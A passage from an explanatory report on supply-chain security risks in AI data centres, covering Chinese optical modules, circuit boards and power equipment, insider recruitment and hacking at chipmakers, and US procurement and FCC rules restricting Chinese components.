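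TPUs may also be a more attractive target for a Chinese agency than Nvidia's chips. A trojan in Nvidia's masks could end up in Chinese clusters too, whereas few TPUs leave the data centres of Google and its partners.

### Chinese optical modules

Nvidia connects the processors inside an NVL72 with copper, but most links between racks are optical and need a module at each end. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each have one connection to a network with three layers of switches, and the network keeps its full bandwidth at every layer. The cluster then needs three links per accelerator, or about 600,000 modules if every link is optical. Using copper for the shortest links would reduce the number.

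Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company, is the largest maker of data-centre modules. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts its share of worldwide revenue in 2025 at about 27%, ahead of the American company Coherent at 17%. The market-research firm Cignal AI estimates that Innolight's share was 34% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. Eoptolink, also Chinese, was second with about 14% ($1.1 billion of a $7.7 billion market). Both firms estimate that Chinese companies together take about 60% of revenue.

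The share is larger for the fast modules that AI clusters use. Innolight and Eoptolink have more than 60% of the market for modules that carry at least 800 gigabits a second, according to LightCounting figures in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026). Many of these modules go to the United States, where Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) concludes that the two companies supply most of the high-speed modules in American data centres.

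Even a Chinese module usually contains an American signal processor and American or Japanese lasers, according to Counterpoint Research. Innolight often assembles and tests its modules for American customers in Thailand, which gives Beijing less direct access to them. But managers in China can still give the factory orders, and the company decides what goes into the modules and what firmware it loads. A 2017 Chinese law requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

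Cignal AI sees "no bona fide security risk" in the optical modules, also called transceivers. It argues that they only convert signals, can't store or analyse data moving at such speeds, and have no management connection of their own to the outside world, and that many large data-centre operators encrypt the traffic anyway. But Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies says in Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* that transceivers "definitely pose a risk".

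Cignal AI's argument is strong against the theft of a whole model. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a megabyte of memory in 10 microseconds. A thief would also have to pick out the valuable data and get it out of the network. Encryption would make a stolen copy useless without the key, but it protects only the links where the operator has turned it on.

The argument does not cover disruption. A module's control chip can switch off its laser, and encryption can't prevent that. If thousands of modules from one maker stopped on the same day, technicians would have trouble finding replacements, because that maker supplies a large part of the world market.

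There is no public evidence that a Chinese supplier has done any of this. Fusion Worldwide says nobody has publicly reported a confirmed case of a Chinese module supplier getting access to data. The company distributes parts, so it is not a neutral source, but American officials arguing for restrictions have not presented such a case either.

### Circuit boards, power and cooling

China makes more than half of the world's bare circuit boards by value, and the United States makes about 4%, according to industry estimates. Victory Giant and WUS, whose main factories are in China, are among the leading makers of boards for AI servers. Taiwanese companies such as Unimicron compete with them.

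Model data pass through a circuit board only along copper wires. As with a package substrate, the board's maker could copy or change the data only by hiding a chip between the layers, which an X-ray would reveal. Weak connections would be much easier to build in.

Power supplies and cooling equipment never handle model data. The largest makers of server power supplies are Taiwanese companies, including Delta and Lite-On, which also have factories in China. Nvidia has listed two Shenzhen companies among its partners for Blackwell racks, Megmeet for power supplies and Envicool for cooling parts.

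| Chinese-made part | Access to model data | Most plausible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optical module | Carries all traffic on one link | Broken links, occasional errors |
| Bare circuit board | Carries data along copper wires | Early failure |
| Server power supply | None | Shutdown or electrical damage |
| Pump or coolant connector | None | Leaks or overheating |
| Grid inverter or battery | None | Loss of power to part of a site |

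Power equipment can still do a lot of harm. An NVL72 draws about 120 kilowatts, and an attacker could remotely turn off a power supply that has a network connection. Servers shut down when their cooling fails, so a sabotaged pump would usually stop a training run without destroying the chips. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they would lose only the work done since the last copy.

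The closest report of hidden hardware in Chinese-made power equipment concerns inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current. In May 2025 Reuters cited two people who said American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, inside some Chinese inverters and batteries. The sources did not name the makers or say how many devices were found. An undocumented radio could be a backdoor or a leftover maintenance feature, but either way it would give someone a way around the owner's firewall.

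### Recruited insiders and intruders

A Chinese agency that wanted to alter the processors themselves would have to get access to a plant in Taiwan or South Korea. It could recruit someone there or break into the chipmaker's network. Prosecutors have brought many cases against insiders at these companies, but the best-known ones involve theft rather than tampering.

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2 nm process. They alleged that a former TSMC engineer who had gone to work for the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron obtained confidential files from two engineers still at TSMC, so that he could help Tokyo Electron win orders for its etching machines. In December the prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The case had no Chinese beneficiary, and the prosecutors did not accuse anyone of changing a layout, a mask or a wafer.

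Korean cases involve China more directly. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people, including former Samsung staff, over the leak of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. The prosecutors said one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Earlier that year they had charged a former SK Hynix employee with photographing thousands of pages of technical documents, some about hybrid bonding, to take a job at Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon.

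Chinese companies have also hidden their role in hiring. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegally recruiting engineers. It accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as cover for an office in Taiwan. SMIC's purpose would have been commercial, but an intelligence agency could approach the same engineers through a similar front.

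Hackers have reached chip companies too. In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described a campaign to steal chip designs and source code from at least seven chip companies in Taiwan, which it linked to China. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that the same group had spent more than two years inside the network of NXP, a chipmaker in the Netherlands. In 2025 the security firm Proofpoint found several Chinese-linked groups sending malicious e-mails to Taiwanese chip companies and to analysts who cover the industry.

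Malicious software has reached TSMC's production machines by accident. In August 2018, staff connected a new tool without first scanning it for viruses, and a variant of the WannaCry worm spread through several factories, stopping production for up to three days. The worm was not aimed at TSMC and changed no chip designs, but a saboteur could use the same route.

The theft cases are good evidence that Chinese companies can recruit people who know how chips are made, but weaker evidence that a recruit could alter a chip. Photographing documents requires only permission to read them, but swapping a standard cell requires permission to change production files, and the new version has to get past later checks. The incentives also differ, since stolen process steps help a Chinese factory at once, while a trojan might stay unused for years and could cause a crisis if TSMC found it.

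An attacker with a stolen chip layout can plan an alteration before recruiting anyone to make it. The published cases therefore shouldn't reassure Nvidia very much, even though none of them describes an altered chip.

### American rules on Chinese parts

Most American restrictions on Chinese components apply to what the government buys. Rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, apply more broadly because they control which electronic products anyone can import or sell.

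| Measure | What it limits | Date | Does it reach private AI data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Government purchases of equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three surveillance companies, and contracts with firms that use it | August 2019 and August 2020 | Only if the owner has federal contracts |
| Section 5949 | Government purchases of products with chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | December 2027 | Not directly |
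| Section 1260H list | Pentagon purchases from Chinese military companies | June 2026 and June 2027 | Not directly |
| FCC component rule | New products with electronics from listed companies | 13 October 2026 | Yes |
| Planned FCC module ban | New models of Chinese optical module | Undecided | Yes |

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act has the widest effect of the purchasing rules. Since August 2020 it has barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use the listed equipment in important systems, even for work unrelated to the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the government, so they have to keep this equipment out of their own networks, while a start-up without federal contracts does not. The law exempts equipment that can neither route user data nor read it, a distinction similar to the one between an optical module and a power supply. But the law's list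 includes no major maker of optical modules or server boards.

Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act will apply from 23 December 2027 to products that companies sell to the government, so a private data centre could still use memory from CXMT. But a server maker may keep such memory out of all its products to avoid running two supply chains.

The Pentagon lists Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of another defence act. In October 2025 the deputy defence secretary recommended adding Innolight and Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon added Innolight in June 2026, and the company disputed the designation, Electronics360 reports. The Pentagon can no longer contract directly with listed companies. From June 2027, it also can't buy their finished products through third parties, though the law exempts components. The listing doesn't prevent Meta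 or Microsoft from buying Innolight's modules.

The FCC's main tool is its Covered List of equipment that national-security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most devices with digital circuits, and many power supplies, need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The FCC cannot approve equipment on the list. Models it approved earlier normally stay legal, but each new model needs its own approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Since October 2025 the FCC has also had a procedure for stopping further imports of an approved model while letting owners keep the ones they have.

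In July 2026 the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended the restrictions to parts inside other companies' products. The FCC now refuses to approve a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the list, if the device would have been ineligible had that company made it. For example, it would refuse a network switch with a Huawei chip. The definition of "logic-bearing" covers almost any part that uses digital techniques and a clock faster than 9,000 pulses a second, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026). It would include the control chip in an optical module but not a bare circuit board.

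The FCC was concerned that such components can accept firmware updates and respond to remote signals that activate dormant code, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This resembles how a hardware trojan works. Within two weeks of the rule taking effect, the agency had blocked two products because they contained HiSilicon parts, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. Wiley adds that no central list names every company whose components trigger the rule, so a server maker has to investigate who owns its suppliers. The FCC has proposed making applicants submit a full list of parts.

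Other additions to the Covered List in 2026 are mostly irrelevant to data centres. The restriction on foreign routers covers models for homes. The one on foreign inverters, which the FCC narrowed in August, covers only those that can feed power into the grid and have a remote connection. It could affect batteries at a data centre, but not a server's power supply, which converts electricity in the opposite direction. In October the FCC also voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing American equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Such laboratories normally handle samples, so the vote does little to prevent tampering with the units that customers receive.

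The Commerce Department has broader powers to block technology from foreign adversaries, and used them against Russian antivirus software in 2024 and Chinese vehicle software in 2025. Cignal AI, citing Reuters, says the department shelved a measure on Chinese data-centre equipment after a trade truce with Beijing. The lawyer Jeydel writes in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's activity raises serious questions about the future of the Commerce office that exercises these powers.

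The FCC has been preparing a ban on new Chinese optical modules since at least August 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies lobbied the White House against it. Executives warned that complying could take up to a decade and that China might stop exporting indium phosphide, which American companies need to make their own modules. On 18 November the plan was still moving forward but could be dropped, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026).

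The ban's effect will depend on its details. If it applies by country of manufacture, Innolight could avoid it by shipping from Thailand. If it applies by company, officials will have to decide whether it covers modules that Innolight builds and an American firm sells under its own name. Officials are also considering a ban only on modules that carry at least 3.2 terabits a second, according to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026). Morgan Stanley doesn't expect production of those modules to increase until 2028, or widespread installation until 2029. Under that version, American companies could keep installing today's Chinese modules in new clusters for at least two more years.
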